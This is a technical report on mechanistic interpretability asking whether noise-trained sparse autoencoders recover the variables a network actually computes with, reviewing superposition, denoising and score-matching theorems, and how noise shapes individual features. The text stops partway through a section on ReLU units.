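# Does training with noise make learned features match the variables a neural network computes with?

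## What separates a variable the model uses from a pattern in its data?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, and researchers have to work out afterwards what steps the network carries out. Much of this work begins by breaking the network's internal signals into simpler parts, called features, in the hope that these are the variables the network computes with. Some researchers add random noise while learning the features, and mathematical results connect this kind of training to the probability distribution of the data. It is a separate question whether those results give any reason to expect features that the network uses. The answer depends on the difference between a variable in a computation and a pattern in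 the numbers that the computation passes along.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, it holds a vector of m numbers called the activation. The individual numbers, called "neurons" in some layers, are poor units of explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews many attempts to interpret neurons one by one, which ran into difficulty because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input.

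Researchers therefore look at directions in the space of activations. On this view each feature has a direction wᵢ and, on any given input, a value fᵢ, and the activation is a weighted sum:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to expect networks to store features along directions. Most of what a network does is linear arithmetic, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out in one step a feature stored this way. There are exceptions, such as days of the week and months, which can each lie on a circle that needs two dimensions.

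If feature directions had to be perpendicular, m numbers could hold at most m features. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions and recover them using a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were nearly always present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. A large layer has far more room for it than a plane, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with m.

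Because the directions overlap, features interfere with each other, and one active feature looks like slight activity in several others. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the smallest case by hand. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h indicates f₁ and a negative h indicates f₂. This threshold rule fails only when both features are present and cancel, which seldom happens when features are rare. With p at 1%, the rule accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear rule accounts for 50% however rare the features are.

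### The sparse autoencoder

In a trained language model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for estimating them. It is a small network, separate from the model under study, and it has two halves:

encoder: z = ReLU(Uh + b)

decoder: ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder compares the activation h with one row of U for each feature, and the offset b keeps a feature at zero until the match is strong enough. The resulting values z then weight the columns of D, which are the feature directions, each of length 1. Their sum plus a constant c gives the reconstruction ĥ. The list of columns is the dictionary, and it is much longer than m so that it has room for features in superposition. The usual loss, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) writes it out, has two terms, averaged over a large sample of activations:

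‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second term is λ times the sum of the feature values, and minimizing it pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Some later designs drop this term and keep only the k largest values, also to make most features zero.

This loss has no term for the layers after h. It weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found models in which a single direction carries up to 99.9% of the variance. A dictionary for such a model can explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss a third of the variance outside that direction. The dominant direction has no unique sparse decomposition, so each training run represents it with different features. On average, 47 of the 50 features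 ranked most important in one run have no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. A dictionary can therefore have a near-perfect reconstruction score even though its most prominent features depend on the run, but the model may still use the dominant direction.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) introduced the standard terms for this distinction in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an Alignment Forum post. *Features of the activations* help explain the statistical structure of a layer's activations, while *features of the model* are the ones along which the model's own computation is organised. They argue that methods that decompose each layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs, will probably find features of the activations and miss features of the model.

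The post suggests a criterion for finding each kind of feature. Features of the activations come from the decomposition that gives the shortest description of a layer's activations, measured in bits. Features of the model come from the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph of the whole network. This graph has a node for every feature and an edge wherever an earlier feature helps compute a later one, and it is simplest when it has few edges and separate modules for circuits that do different things. Neither description length nor graph simplicity is easy to compute for a real model, but description length can be computed from recorded activations alone, while the graph also requires knowing what the network does with them.

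A network's activations can contain patterns that its computation doesn't use. Some come from the data. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a network that takes two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated, although every example in the data happens to lie on one intricate curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and a good dictionary will describe it, but no step of the computation depends on it. Other patterns may come from the way the activations are built. Shi and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Hänni and colleagues that in suitable networks with random weights, the logical AND of every pair of inputs can be read from the activations to within a small error. These networks are untrained, so they haven't learned to use the ANDs. This report calls both kinds of pattern data artefacts. It calls a quantity a computational variable if later parts of the network read it, so that changing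 it changes what they compute.

Trained language models also contain high-variance patterns that have little effect on their output. According to Shi and colleagues, Braun and colleagues found in 2024 that an ordinary SAE had 593 features clustered around one direction of high variance. When Braun's team replaced the activation's value along that direction with its value from another input, at every position after the first token, the model's output barely changed. An SAE trained partly on the model's output had only two features in the same cluster.

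The dictionary an SAE learns also depends on its training data, even when the model is unchanged. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on general web-style text lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had them. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, since a dictionary cannot include a variable that its training examples never activate. Sharkey and colleagues still consider the dependence undesirable in a method meant to find a network's fundamental units of computation. We would also expect it if the method were describing the data distribution.

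Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a scale that helps to distinguish variables the model uses from patterns in its data. The weakest claim is that the activation carries some information about the feature. Stronger claims are that a specified kind of decoder can read the feature's value accurately, and then that the method has recovered the right direction. These three claims concern only the activations. The higher claims involve the rest of the model: that its behaviour survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation, then that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway, and finally that an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Evidence for a lower claim does not establish a higher one. In one study the survey covers, removing a single neuron that detects French text raised the loss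 of a model with 70 million parameters by 8%, but removing a neuron that also detects French from a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised its loss by only 0.2%.

### A network that draws animals

A thought experiment from an online discussion of SAEs shows how learned features can fail to match the model's variables even when the dictionary works perfectly. Suppose a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process the request and produce fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers do only geometry, turning those numbers into shapes without ever identifying the animal.

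If we train an SAE on activations from the second half, using requests for a thousand different animals, it may well find features such as "giraffe" and "elephant". With a larger dictionary, it might also find "fat giraffe".

If the dictionary has room for an entry per animal and the encoder can activate the right one, training will tend towards those entries because they reduce the sparsity penalty. Suppose the fifty variables have perpendicular directions of length 1, and all fifty equal 1 for some animal. The activation then has length √50, or about 7.1. A dictionary of attributes reconstructs it exactly with fifty active features, for a sparsity penalty of 50λ. A dictionary with an entry for this animal also reconstructs it exactly, but with one active feature of value 7.1, for a penalty of 7.1λ. The ratio differs for other animals, but the attributes never have the lower penalty, because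 the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components is at least as large as its length.

The animal dictionary is accurate, sparse and easy to read, but it describes the second half of the network poorly. If someone sets the fifty numbers by hand to suit a unicorn, the network will draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none and the first thirty layers could never have produced those settings. Someone who knew the fifty variables could predict that drawing, but someone with only a list of a thousand animals could not, because the list doesn't include unicorns.

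Adding the "giraffe" direction to an activation would change the drawing, because that direction is a mixture of fifty quantities that the later layers do use. An intervention test therefore has to check more than whether the drawing changes, or it would wrongly count "giraffe" as a variable the model computes with.

A network can also compute with more than one set of variables. Suppose some later components look up facts about giraffes, while others handle size in the same way for animals, houses and economies. "Giraffe" and "size" would then both be computational variables. But a dictionary couldn't include all the animals and all the attributes, each at the value the network reads, and still sum to the activation. Either set alone already accounts for the activation, so the two together would sum to twice as much. Whether the network uses a feature therefore has to be judged one feature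 at a time, and a dictionary can be partly right.

People disagree about how closely a language model resembles the drawing machine, and about how much weight to give a related example about colours and shapes. Here it is enough that such a network could exist.

### Where noise could help, and where it enters

Training with noise might help learned features match the variables a model uses, for two reasons. First, a system that learns to remove noise from data has to learn where the data are dense. In well-understood cases its corrections give the score, which is the gradient of the log probability density, so there is theory about what such training finds. Second, superposition already exposes every layer to interference, so a variable that later layers depend on should survive small disturbances, while an accidental pattern in the activations may not.

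"Training with noise" covers several procedures, however, and they differ in what they could possibly detect. Write F for the readout, the part of the network after the layer in question, taken as a function of the activation h. Noise can enter at these places:

- The input text. The researcher masks or replaces some tokens, runs the network on the damaged text, and trains the dictionary to recover the activation that the clean text produces. The earlier layers turn the damage into a disturbance of h, so its shape reflects what they compute. F plays no part.
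- The activation. The researcher adds a random vector ε to h and asks for h back, which makes the error term ‖h − ĥ(h + ε)‖². No layer of the network processes the noise, and F is again absent.
- The model's components, with the output as the target. The researcher disturbs or partly removes internal pieces of the model, lets the computation run to the end, and measures how far the output moves. If the disturbance turns h into h̃, the loss compares F(h̃) with F(h), and a change that the readout ignores costs nothing.

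We can state the question as a falsifiable claim about two dictionaries trained on the same layer of a network, with the same size and average number of active features. One is trained with a stated kind of corruption and the other without. The claim is that interventions on the noise-trained dictionary's features have effects closer to those we would expect if the network used those features, and that the denoising objective is the reason.

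The claim that training with noise makes learned features match the variables a network computes with can be theoretical or practical. The theoretical claim is that the theorems on denoising imply this improvement for every network that meets their assumptions. A single network that meets them and still yields features it does not use would refute this. The drawing machine suggests where to look for one, since a giraffe is still recognisable after a little noise is added to its fifty attributes. The practical claim is only that the improvement occurs in trained language models. A fair comparison would count against it if noise made features more stable, or easier for people to interpret, but did not change the outcome of interventions. The comparison has to hold sparsity fixed, because a dictionary with more active features usually reconstructs the activation better and so disturbs the model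 less, whatever its features are.

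## What does a network learn when it is trained to remove noise?

The theoretical claim depends on what the theorems about denoising prove. The oldest of them come from the statistics of the 1950s, and they hold for any data in the form of vectors, activations included. Let h be a clean vector from a distribution with density p(h), and let noise turn it into

x = h + ε

where each component of ε is an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance s². A denoiser is a function r that takes x and returns an estimate of h. Training adjusts r to make the average of ‖h − r(x)‖² as small as possible. If r consists of the encoder and decoder of a dictionary, this is the error term for noise added to the activation.

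### The best estimate is an average

Fix one noisy point x. Many clean vectors could have led to it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each is proportional to p(h), which measures how common it is in the data, times the chance that the noise would carry it to x. Statisticians call this distribution over h the posterior. The denoiser returns a single vector r(x), and its expected squared error at x splits into two parts:

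E[‖h − r(x)‖² | x] = ‖r(x) − E[h | x]‖² + E[‖h − E[h | x]‖² | x]

Here E[… | x] means the average over the posterior. The last term is the spread of the posterior around its mean, which no denoiser can reduce. The term before it is zero when r(x) equals E[h | x], so the best denoiser, r*, returns the posterior mean.

So far the argument has used only the squared error, so it holds for any kind of corruption. The next step needs Gaussian noise. Adding noise blurs the density of the data, and the noisy points have the smoothed density

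p_s(x) = ∫ p(h) g(x − h) dh

where g is the density of the noise. Differentiating a Gaussian multiplies it by a displacement: the gradient of g(x − h) with respect to x is g(x − h)(h − x)/s². Differentiating the integral then gives

∇p_s(x) = (1/s²) ∫ (h − x) p(h) g(x − h) dh = p_s(x) · (r*(x) − x)/s²

because p(h)g(x − h)/p_s(x) is the posterior density of h, and averaging h − x over the posterior gives r*(x) − x. Dividing both sides by p_s(x) turns the left side into the score, ∇log p_s(x), and rearranging gives

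r*(x) = x + s² ∇log p_s(x)

The best correction to a noisy point is s² times the score of the smoothed density. Arponen, Herranen and Valpola (2017), in *On the exact relationship between the denoising function and the data distribution*, prove the formula in this form for noise of any size. The formula itself is much older. *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) traces the one-dimensional version to the statistician Herbert Robbins, who credited Maurice Tweedie, and adds that Koichi Miyasawa found it independently.

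Training uses only pairs of clean and noisy vectors, never the density itself, yet Arponen and colleagues show that the density can be recovered completely from the best denoiser. Integrating the score gives log p_s up to a constant, and undoing the blur gives p. The best denoiser and the data density therefore determine each other in principle, although undoing the blur is numerically unstable in practice.

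The formula does not cover every kind of noise training. If a researcher masks some tokens and trains a dictionary to recover the clean activation, the best output is still the posterior mean of the clean activation given the damaged one. But masking does not add Gaussian noise to the activation, so the correction need not be a multiple of any score.

### How the estimate responds to a small step

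The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of r*. Multiplying it by a small step in x gives the resulting change in the estimate. To compute it, note that moving x changes only the weights that the posterior gives to the various clean vectors. The logarithm of the posterior density is log p(h) − ‖x − h‖²/2s² − log p_s(x), plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (h − x)/s² − ∇log p_s(x), which the score formula simplifies to (h − r*(x))/s². Hence

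J(x) = E[h (h − r*(x))ᵀ | x] / s² = Cov[h | x] / s²

where Cov[h | x] is the posterior covariance, the matrix that describes how far the plausible clean vectors spread in each direction. The estimate responds most in the directions where the noisy point leaves the clean one most uncertain. Differentiating the score formula directly gives a second expression for the same matrix, J(x) = I + s²∇²log p_s(x), so the Jacobian also measures how the log density curves.

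This result has no agreed name. *DUO* (2026) attributes it to Miyasawa, while *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) credits its first derivation to a 1971 paper by Hatsell and Nolte.

A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, and *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) points out that an ideal denoiser's Jacobian must therefore have both properties. Sarkar (2026), in *Score Shocks*, cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which trained networks fell short of this ideal because their corrections were not exactly the gradient of any function. Sarkar attributes the discrepancy to approximation error, since the exact score is always a gradient. An asymmetric Jacobian therefore suggests that a denoiser has not reached the optimum the theorems describe.

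### Two data points

The simplest useful example has one dimension and two data points. Ambrogioni (2023), in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models*, uses it to study diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in many small steps. Let h be −1 or +1, each with probability ½. Given x, the posterior probability of +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2x/s²)). The posterior mean is this probability minus the probability of −1, which works out as

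r*(x) = tanh(x/s²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

When s = 0.5 and x = 0.5, the probability that the clean point was +1 is about 98.2%, and the denoiser returns about 0.964. The correction is about 0.464, and dividing it by s² = 0.25 gives a score of about 1.86. The score is positive because the smoothed density rises towards +1.

In one dimension the Jacobian is a single number, (1 − tanh²(x/s²))/s². At x = 0, where the two data points are equally plausible, it equals 4, so a small step in x moves the estimate four times as far. At x = 1 it is about 0.005, so the same step hardly moves the estimate.

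If the noise is raised to s = 1.2 and x stays at 0.5, the denoiser returns about 0.33 and the score is about −0.12. The correction now points towards 0, where there are no data, because the blur has merged the two peaks into one. The second expression for the Jacobian gives the curvature of log p_s at 0 as (J(0) − 1)/s², where J(0) = 1/s². The curvature is positive when s is below 1, so there is a valley between two peaks, and negative when s is above 1, so 0 is the only peak. Even when s is below 1, the peaks need not be at the data. At s = 0.9, for example, they are near ±0.70.

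For two points at −a and +a, the threshold is s = a. The noise level therefore sets the finest structure visible as separate peaks in the smoothed density. Sarkar replaces the two points with two Gaussian clusters, whose own variance adds to that of the noise. He also cites work from 2024 in which nested clusters split in stages as the noise falls, coarse groups first. The threshold also depends on the kind of corruption. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) uses the same two points with a process that shrinks the data as it adds noise, and finds a different critical level.

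With N data points, the best denoiser returns a weighted average of them all, with weights that fall off quickly with distance from x. At low noise, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest point. *Physics Matters in PnP* calls this a memorization effect. Real training sets are finite, so a network that minimized its training loss perfectly would return recorded activations instead of learning the smoother density they came from.

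The drawing machine from the previous section shows how this could matter for interpretability. Suppose each of its thousand animals always produces its own fixed set of fifty numbers. At low noise, the best denoiser would replace the settings for a unicorn with those of the closest real animal, even though the later layers could have drawn the unicorn.

### Which reconstruction functions the theorems cover

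The derivation allowed r to take any value at any x. A real autoencoder has a fixed number of hidden units between its input and output, so it can only compute some functions. The first result linking denoising autoencoders to the score applied to a restricted family of these autoencoders.

In *A Connection Between Score Matching and Denoising Autoencoders* (2011), Pascal Vincent began with a model density q and its score, ψ(x) = ∇log q(x). Score matching is a way to fit such a model by making ψ agree with the score of the data. It avoids computing the constant that makes q integrate to 1, which is often intractable. Vincent set r(x) = x + s²ψ(x) and used the fact that (h − x)/s² is the score of the noisy points that come from one known h. Substituting r gives

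E‖ψ(x) − (h − x)/s²‖² = E‖r(x) − h‖² / s⁴

The right side is the denoising loss divided by a constant. Vincent proved that minimizing the left side is equivalent to score matching on the smoothed density p_s. So for a denoiser of this form, learning to remove noise is the same as fitting a density model, at any noise level.

The restriction is that r(x) − x must be the gradient of a single function, so the Jacobian of r must be symmetric everywhere. An autoencoder with one hidden layer satisfies this if its decoder matrix is the transpose of its encoder matrix. Sparse autoencoders usually learn the two matrices separately. Their Jacobian at a given point is the sum, over the active features, of each feature's direction times its row of the encoder, and the design does not guarantee that this sum is symmetric.

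Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, removed the restriction. They let r be any function and proved that, as s goes to 0, the best one satisfies

r*(x) = x + s² ∇log p(x) + o(s²)

where o(s²) is an error that shrinks faster than s². The score here belongs to the clean density p, whereas Vincent's result and the exact formula concern the smoothed density p_s. In return, the theorem needs small noise and a smooth density that is not zero at x. The two-point example fails the second condition, although the exact formula handles it. The limit also holds separately for each x, so noise that is small enough at one point may be too large at another. To read the score off a trained network, Alain and Bengio further assume what they call a perfect world, with unlimited data, no constraint on r and training that reaches the true minimum.

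They also proved a version without any noise, which helps to explain why denoising works. For small ε, r(h + ε) is approximately r(h) + J(h)ε, where J is now the Jacobian of whatever r the network computes. Putting this into the loss and averaging over the noise gives approximately

E[‖h − r(h)‖² + s²‖J(h)‖²]

where ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of J. Training with a little noise is therefore close to training on clean data with a penalty on sensitivity. The reconstruction error requires r to respond to the differences that occur among real data points, and the penalty suppresses its response to everything else. Alain and Bengio proved that minimizing this penalized loss leads to the same limit. They suggested that sparse autoencoders fit the same qualitative pattern, since sparsity also works against reconstruction, but they left that case to future work.

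Alain and Bengio's experiments agree with the theory where its assumptions hold. In one dimension, they solved for the best r exactly on a grid of 1,000 points, and the estimated score approached the true one as they lowered s from 1.00 to 0.06. They then trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points from a spiral in the plane. Its corrections pointed to the nearest arm of the spiral and almost vanished on the arms. They also vanished halfway between two arms, where they change direction, so a point with a small correction is not always probable. Alain and Bengio trained this network several times and showed two of the most visually appealing results, so the pictures are evidence of what such a network can learn, but not of how reliably it learns it.

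In another run, the noise was so weak that hardly any training points fell away from the spiral, and the network's corrections there were wildly wrong. With stronger noise, on a curve in ten dimensions, the network seemed to learn a blurred version of the density, as the exact formula predicts. Bengio, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models*, report that the best results in practice come from noise comparable to the range of the data, which is too large for the small-noise theorem to apply. They proposed learning the whole posterior distribution and not only its mean. This method also recovers the data distribution, because alternately corrupting a point and drawing a clean one from the learned posterior produces samples from it. It works for almost any kind of corruption and for discrete data too.

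A noise-trained dictionary meets few of these conditions exactly. It can combine only a few features at a time, its loss usually includes a sparsity penalty, and it learns from a finite sample. The theorems describe the function that training would approach without these limits, so researchers have to measure how close a particular dictionary comes to it.

### Near a manifold

When the data lie close to a line or surface, the Jacobian shrinks displacements away from it more than displacements along it. Suppose the data form a narrow Gaussian band in the plane, with a standard deviation of 1 along the band and 0.01 across it. If the noise has standard deviation s, the Jacobian multiplies a step in a direction of variance v by v/(v + s²). With s = 0.1, the best denoiser keeps 99% of a displacement along the band and 1% of a displacement across it. A displacement of 0.1 along the band is small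 compared with the variation in the data, so most of it is probably real. Across the band, the data seldom stray by more than 0.02, so a displacement of 0.1 is almost certainly noise.

A curved manifold behaves in nearly the same way if the noise is small compared with its radius of curvature. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) derives a posterior variance of order s² along such a surface and at most of order s⁴/τ² across it, where τ is a lower bound on the radius of curvature. Dividing by s² gives a Jacobian of order 1 along the surface and at most of order s²/τ² across it. The denoiser still responds slightly to steps across the surface because the plausible clean points lie on a curved patch, which bends slightly out of its tangent plane. For data spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, with s = 0.1, the denoiser keeps about 99.5% of a small step along the circle and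 about 0.5% of a step across it.

One can therefore read the local shape of the data from a trained denoiser. Alain and Bengio observe that near a manifold the Jacobian should have eigenvalues close to 1 for directions along it and smaller ones for directions across it. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues near 1 span the tangent space, the flat space that best fits the manifold at that point, and their number is the manifold's dimension. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) instead uses the Jacobian of the score, (J − I)/s², whose eigenvalues are small in magnitude along the manifold and large in magnitude across it. On the circle they are about −0.5 and −99.5. The paper uses this contrast to keep paths close to the data. According to the paper, the score learned at the lowest noise level is usually poor away from the manifold, where Alain and Bengio's spiral network also failed.

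This reading works only near the data. In the two-point example, the Jacobian equals 4 at x = 0, even though two separate points have no tangent direction. The large value reflects uncertainty about which of the two points the noisy input came from.

Even near the data, the tangent space does not determine a set of axes. If the data spread equally in two directions along a surface, the two eigenvalues are equal, and any pair of perpendicular directions in the tangent plane can serve as eigenvectors. A dictionary must use particular directions, but the Jacobian here gives no reason to choose one pair over another.

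### What distributional autoencoders add

A recent result connects the score to an encoder, which is closer to what interpretability needs. The encoder is part of a method that Shen and Meinshausen introduced in *Distributional Principal Autoencoders* (2024). The encoder e maps each data point to a code of k numbers. All the points with the same code form a level set, like a contour line on a map. An ordinary decoder returns one reconstruction per code, but this one also takes random Gaussian numbers as input and learns to return samples with the same distribution as the data on the level set. The encoder learns to assign codes so that the data within each level set are as similar as possible. The method uses random numbers but does not corrupt the data, so its objective is not denoising.

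Leban (2025), in *Distributional Autoencoders Know the Score*, proves that the shape of the level sets depends on the score. Let c be the centre of mass of the data on a level set, and R² their mean squared distance from it. For an optimal encoder and almost every point y on the level set, the vectors

2(y − c) / (R² − ‖y − c‖²)  and  ∇log p(y)

have the same components in the directions in which the code changes. There are k such directions, so the code's length determines how much of the score the theorem constrains. The result is exact and does not need a limit of small noise. It assumes a smooth density, a smooth encoder, and a code whose k numbers really do vary independently near almost every point of the level set.

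Leban tested the theorem on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian and on a mixture of three Gaussians. For each of the two code numbers, the average absolute cosine between the vectors was 1.00. This may be weaker support than it appears, because a single code number changes in only one direction at each point of the plane, and any two nonzero vectors projected onto the same line have an absolute cosine of 1. If Leban projected onto each number's own direction, the test could not have failed. In the Gaussian case, the formula's denominator is also close to zero for the second code number. That number roughly measured the distance from the centre, so its level sets were nearly circles, on which ‖y − c‖² is close to R² everywhere.

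The second theorem concerns intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the manifold. Suppose the encoder can best approximate the data with K′ numbers, where K′ is at least the manifold's dimension. Then in an optimal encoder with more than K′ numbers, the extra ones carry no further information about the data once the first K′ are known. They may repeat the earlier ones in another form. One could estimate the dimension by testing when additional code numbers stop adding information. The proofs of the two theorems cover different versions of the objective, although Leban presents both results as holding for a single model. The score theorem uses squared distance to measure the spread within a level set, while the dimension theorem requires an exponent strictly below 2. In the experiments, the squared version gave similar results on dimension.

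The theorem limits how many numbers a description needs, but many different descriptions usually have that many numbers. For the two-dimensional Gaussian, the encoder learned something close to an angle and a radius, but a network could equally well compute with the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the same points.

### A density and a function

These theorems all relate the density of the data to a function, either a denoiser or an encoder. None of them has a term for the hidden units that compute the function. Alain and Bengio stress that their result does not depend on how the autoencoder is built. That is why it applies so widely, but also why it gives no reason to prefer one dictionary over another if both compute the same r. For example, replacing any feature of a sparse autoencoder with two copies at half strength changes the dictionary but not r, so everything the theorem implies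 about r stays the same.

The theorems also do not include the readout F. Suppose two networks have activations at some layer that form exactly the narrow band described earlier, but the later layers of one use only the position along the band, and those of the other use only the position across it. The density is the same for both networks, so the best denoiser is too, and it removes 99% of any displacement across the band. In the second network, position across the band is the only variable in the layer that affects the output. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) makes a related point about the derivative of a language model's final activations with respect to earlier ones: two models can have identical distributions of activations and still respond differently to a step that leaves the manifold.

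## How does noise change the individual features of a dictionary?

The theorems on denoising describe the whole reconstruction function but don't determine its hidden units. A real dictionary has a limited number of features and a fixed kind of encoder, and within those limits noise affects which features training finds. The effect is easiest to calculate when everything is linear.

### The linear case

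Suppose the activations have mean zero and variance v along some direction, and are uncorrelated with the other directions. A linear feature reads the noisy coordinate x = h + ε along that direction and returns wx. Its expected squared error is

E[(h − wx)²] = (1 − w)²v + w²s²

The first part is signal lost by shrinking, and the second is noise let through. The best weight is w = v/(v + s²), the same multiplier as for the narrow band in the previous section, and it leaves an error of vs²/(v + s²). Without the feature, the dictionary can only return the mean, and the error is v. Including the feature therefore lowers the error by

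v − vs²/(v + s²) = v²/(v + s²)

With noise of variance s² = 1, directions with variances of 4 and 0.25 get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their features lower the error by 3.2 and 0.05. Without noise, they would lower it by 4 and 0.25. A dictionary with room for only one feature therefore represents the high-variance direction in both cases. This reduction in error always increases with a direction's variance v, so noise of equal strength in every direction never changes the ranking. It does increase the ratio between the two reductions, here from 16 to 64. If each feature added a fixed penalty of 0.1, both features would lower the total loss without noise, but only the first would with noise.

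Noise that is stronger in some directions than in others can change how the directions rank by gain. If the noise variance is 16 along a direction of variance 4, and 0.1 along a direction of variance 1, the gains are 0.2 and about 0.91. This could happen when a researcher corrupts the input text, because the model's earlier layers then determine how strong the noise is in each direction.

A linear dictionary with two or more features can also compute the same r with different features. With two, any pair of directions that spans the same plane works, given a suitable encoder. Noise therefore determines the plane and the shrinkage within it, but not the individual features. Only a nonlinear encoder can make some directions in the plane better than others.

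### Why the small-noise penalty does not explain sparse features

In *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, Bishop (1995) studied weak input noise in any network that minimizes squared error. Expanding the network's output to second order in the noise and averaging shows that the noise adds two terms to the loss, both proportional to s². One is the squared size of the Jacobian, ‖J‖². The other is the network's remaining error multiplied by the second derivatives of its output. Bishop showed that this error term vanishes, to order s², at the minimum of the loss, where the output is very close to the average target. That leaves s²‖J‖², the penalty on sensitivity that Alain and Bengio later used for autoencoders.

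Bishop's simplification assumes a network flexible enough to output the average target. An autoencoder's target for a clean activation is the activation itself, which a dictionary with few active features cannot reproduce exactly, so the error term may remain. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero except where a unit switches on or off, so the term that the simplification removes acts only at these thresholds.

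The remaining penalty can be written in terms of features. Let uⱼ be a feature's encoder row and dⱼ its direction. Because J is the sum of dⱼuⱼᵀ over the active features, its squared size is

‖J‖² = Σⱼₖ (dⱼ·dₖ)(uⱼ·uₖ)

where j and k run over the active features. If each uⱼ equals dⱼ and has length 1, this is the number of active features plus the squared overlaps between different ones. A sparser dictionary has a lower penalty, so one might expect the penalty to produce sparse features.

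Gradient descent, however, responds to the penalty's derivatives. To switch a feature off on some inputs, training has to lower its offset b. At almost every data point, a tiny change in b leaves the same features active and J unchanged, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues pointed out this problem in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (2015). They tested it on handwritten digits and small image patches, using autoencoders with 1,000 hidden units and encoder rows held at length 1. The fraction of active units stayed flat when they increased the weight of two penalties closely related to Bishop's, but fell when they increased the amount of real noise.

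Arpit and colleagues attributed the difference to estimating the loss from few noise samples. The loss also has a term proportional to the noise, which averages to zero over infinitely many samples but not over the few used in one training step. Training with only this term added to the ordinary loss did make the units sparser. Another possible explanation is that the average loss already favours sparse units in a way that the small-noise approximation misses.

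### Noise on the feature values

Noise can also enter inside the dictionary. Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014), in *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, compared noise on the input with noise on the hidden units, before and after their nonlinearity. If the decoder is linear, independent noise on the feature values adds exactly

Σⱼ Var(noiseⱼ)‖dⱼ‖²

to the expected squared error. Poole and colleagues noticed that noise with a variance equal to the unit's own value gives a penalty that favours sparsity. A sparse autoencoder's directions have length 1, so noise of variance λzⱼ on each value adds λ‖z‖₁, which is the usual sparsity penalty. In this sense an ordinary sparse autoencoder is already equivalent to one with noisy feature values.

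Dropout on the feature values, which sets randomly chosen values to zero, favors redundant features. Its penalty is proportional to the sum of (zⱼ‖dⱼ‖)², so a single feature that contributes 2 to the reconstruction adds 4 to the sum, while two copies that contribute 1 each add 2 in total. Gaussian noise on the activation neither favors nor penalizes such copies, because they leave r unchanged.

### Three pressures on a ReLU unit

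In *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to the input of an autoencoder with one hidden layer of ReLU units and no sparsity penalty. They calculated the average loss over the noise without using the small-noise approximation.

Before the ReLU, a unit computes a match a = u·h + b. Noise on the input adds a Gaussian error to a, with standard deviation t = s‖u‖. The ReLU then cuts off everything below zero. This removes part of the lower tail but none of the upper one, so on average the noise raises the unit's value. Bricken and colleagues base their argument on this shift and on the mean squared change in the value. For a Gaussian error, the two work out as follows:

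| Distance of a from the threshold | Average shift | Squared change, unit off | Squared change, unit on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40t | 0.50t² | 0.50t² |
| t | 0.083t | 0.075t² | 0.76t² |
| 2t | 0.008t | 0.006t² | 0.96t² |

A unit well below its threshold blocks almost all the noise, while a unit well above it passes nearly all. The paper's printed formula for a unit that is off omits the distance to the threshold and so gives a larger squared change, 0.40t² at a distance of t. This is still less than the change for a unit equally far above the threshold. Units should therefore be kept off by default with a negative offset, and switch on only when their contribution to the reconstruction outweighs the noise they let in.

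The average shift shrinks quickly with distance from the threshold. From this, Bricken and colleagues infer a pressure towards a wide margin, meaning that an active unit should be far above zero. This inference is less secure, because the loss multiplies the shift by the noise-free reconstruction error, which can have either sign, so a shift sometimes helps. The values in the last column also rise with distance, which pulls an active unit back towards the threshold. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

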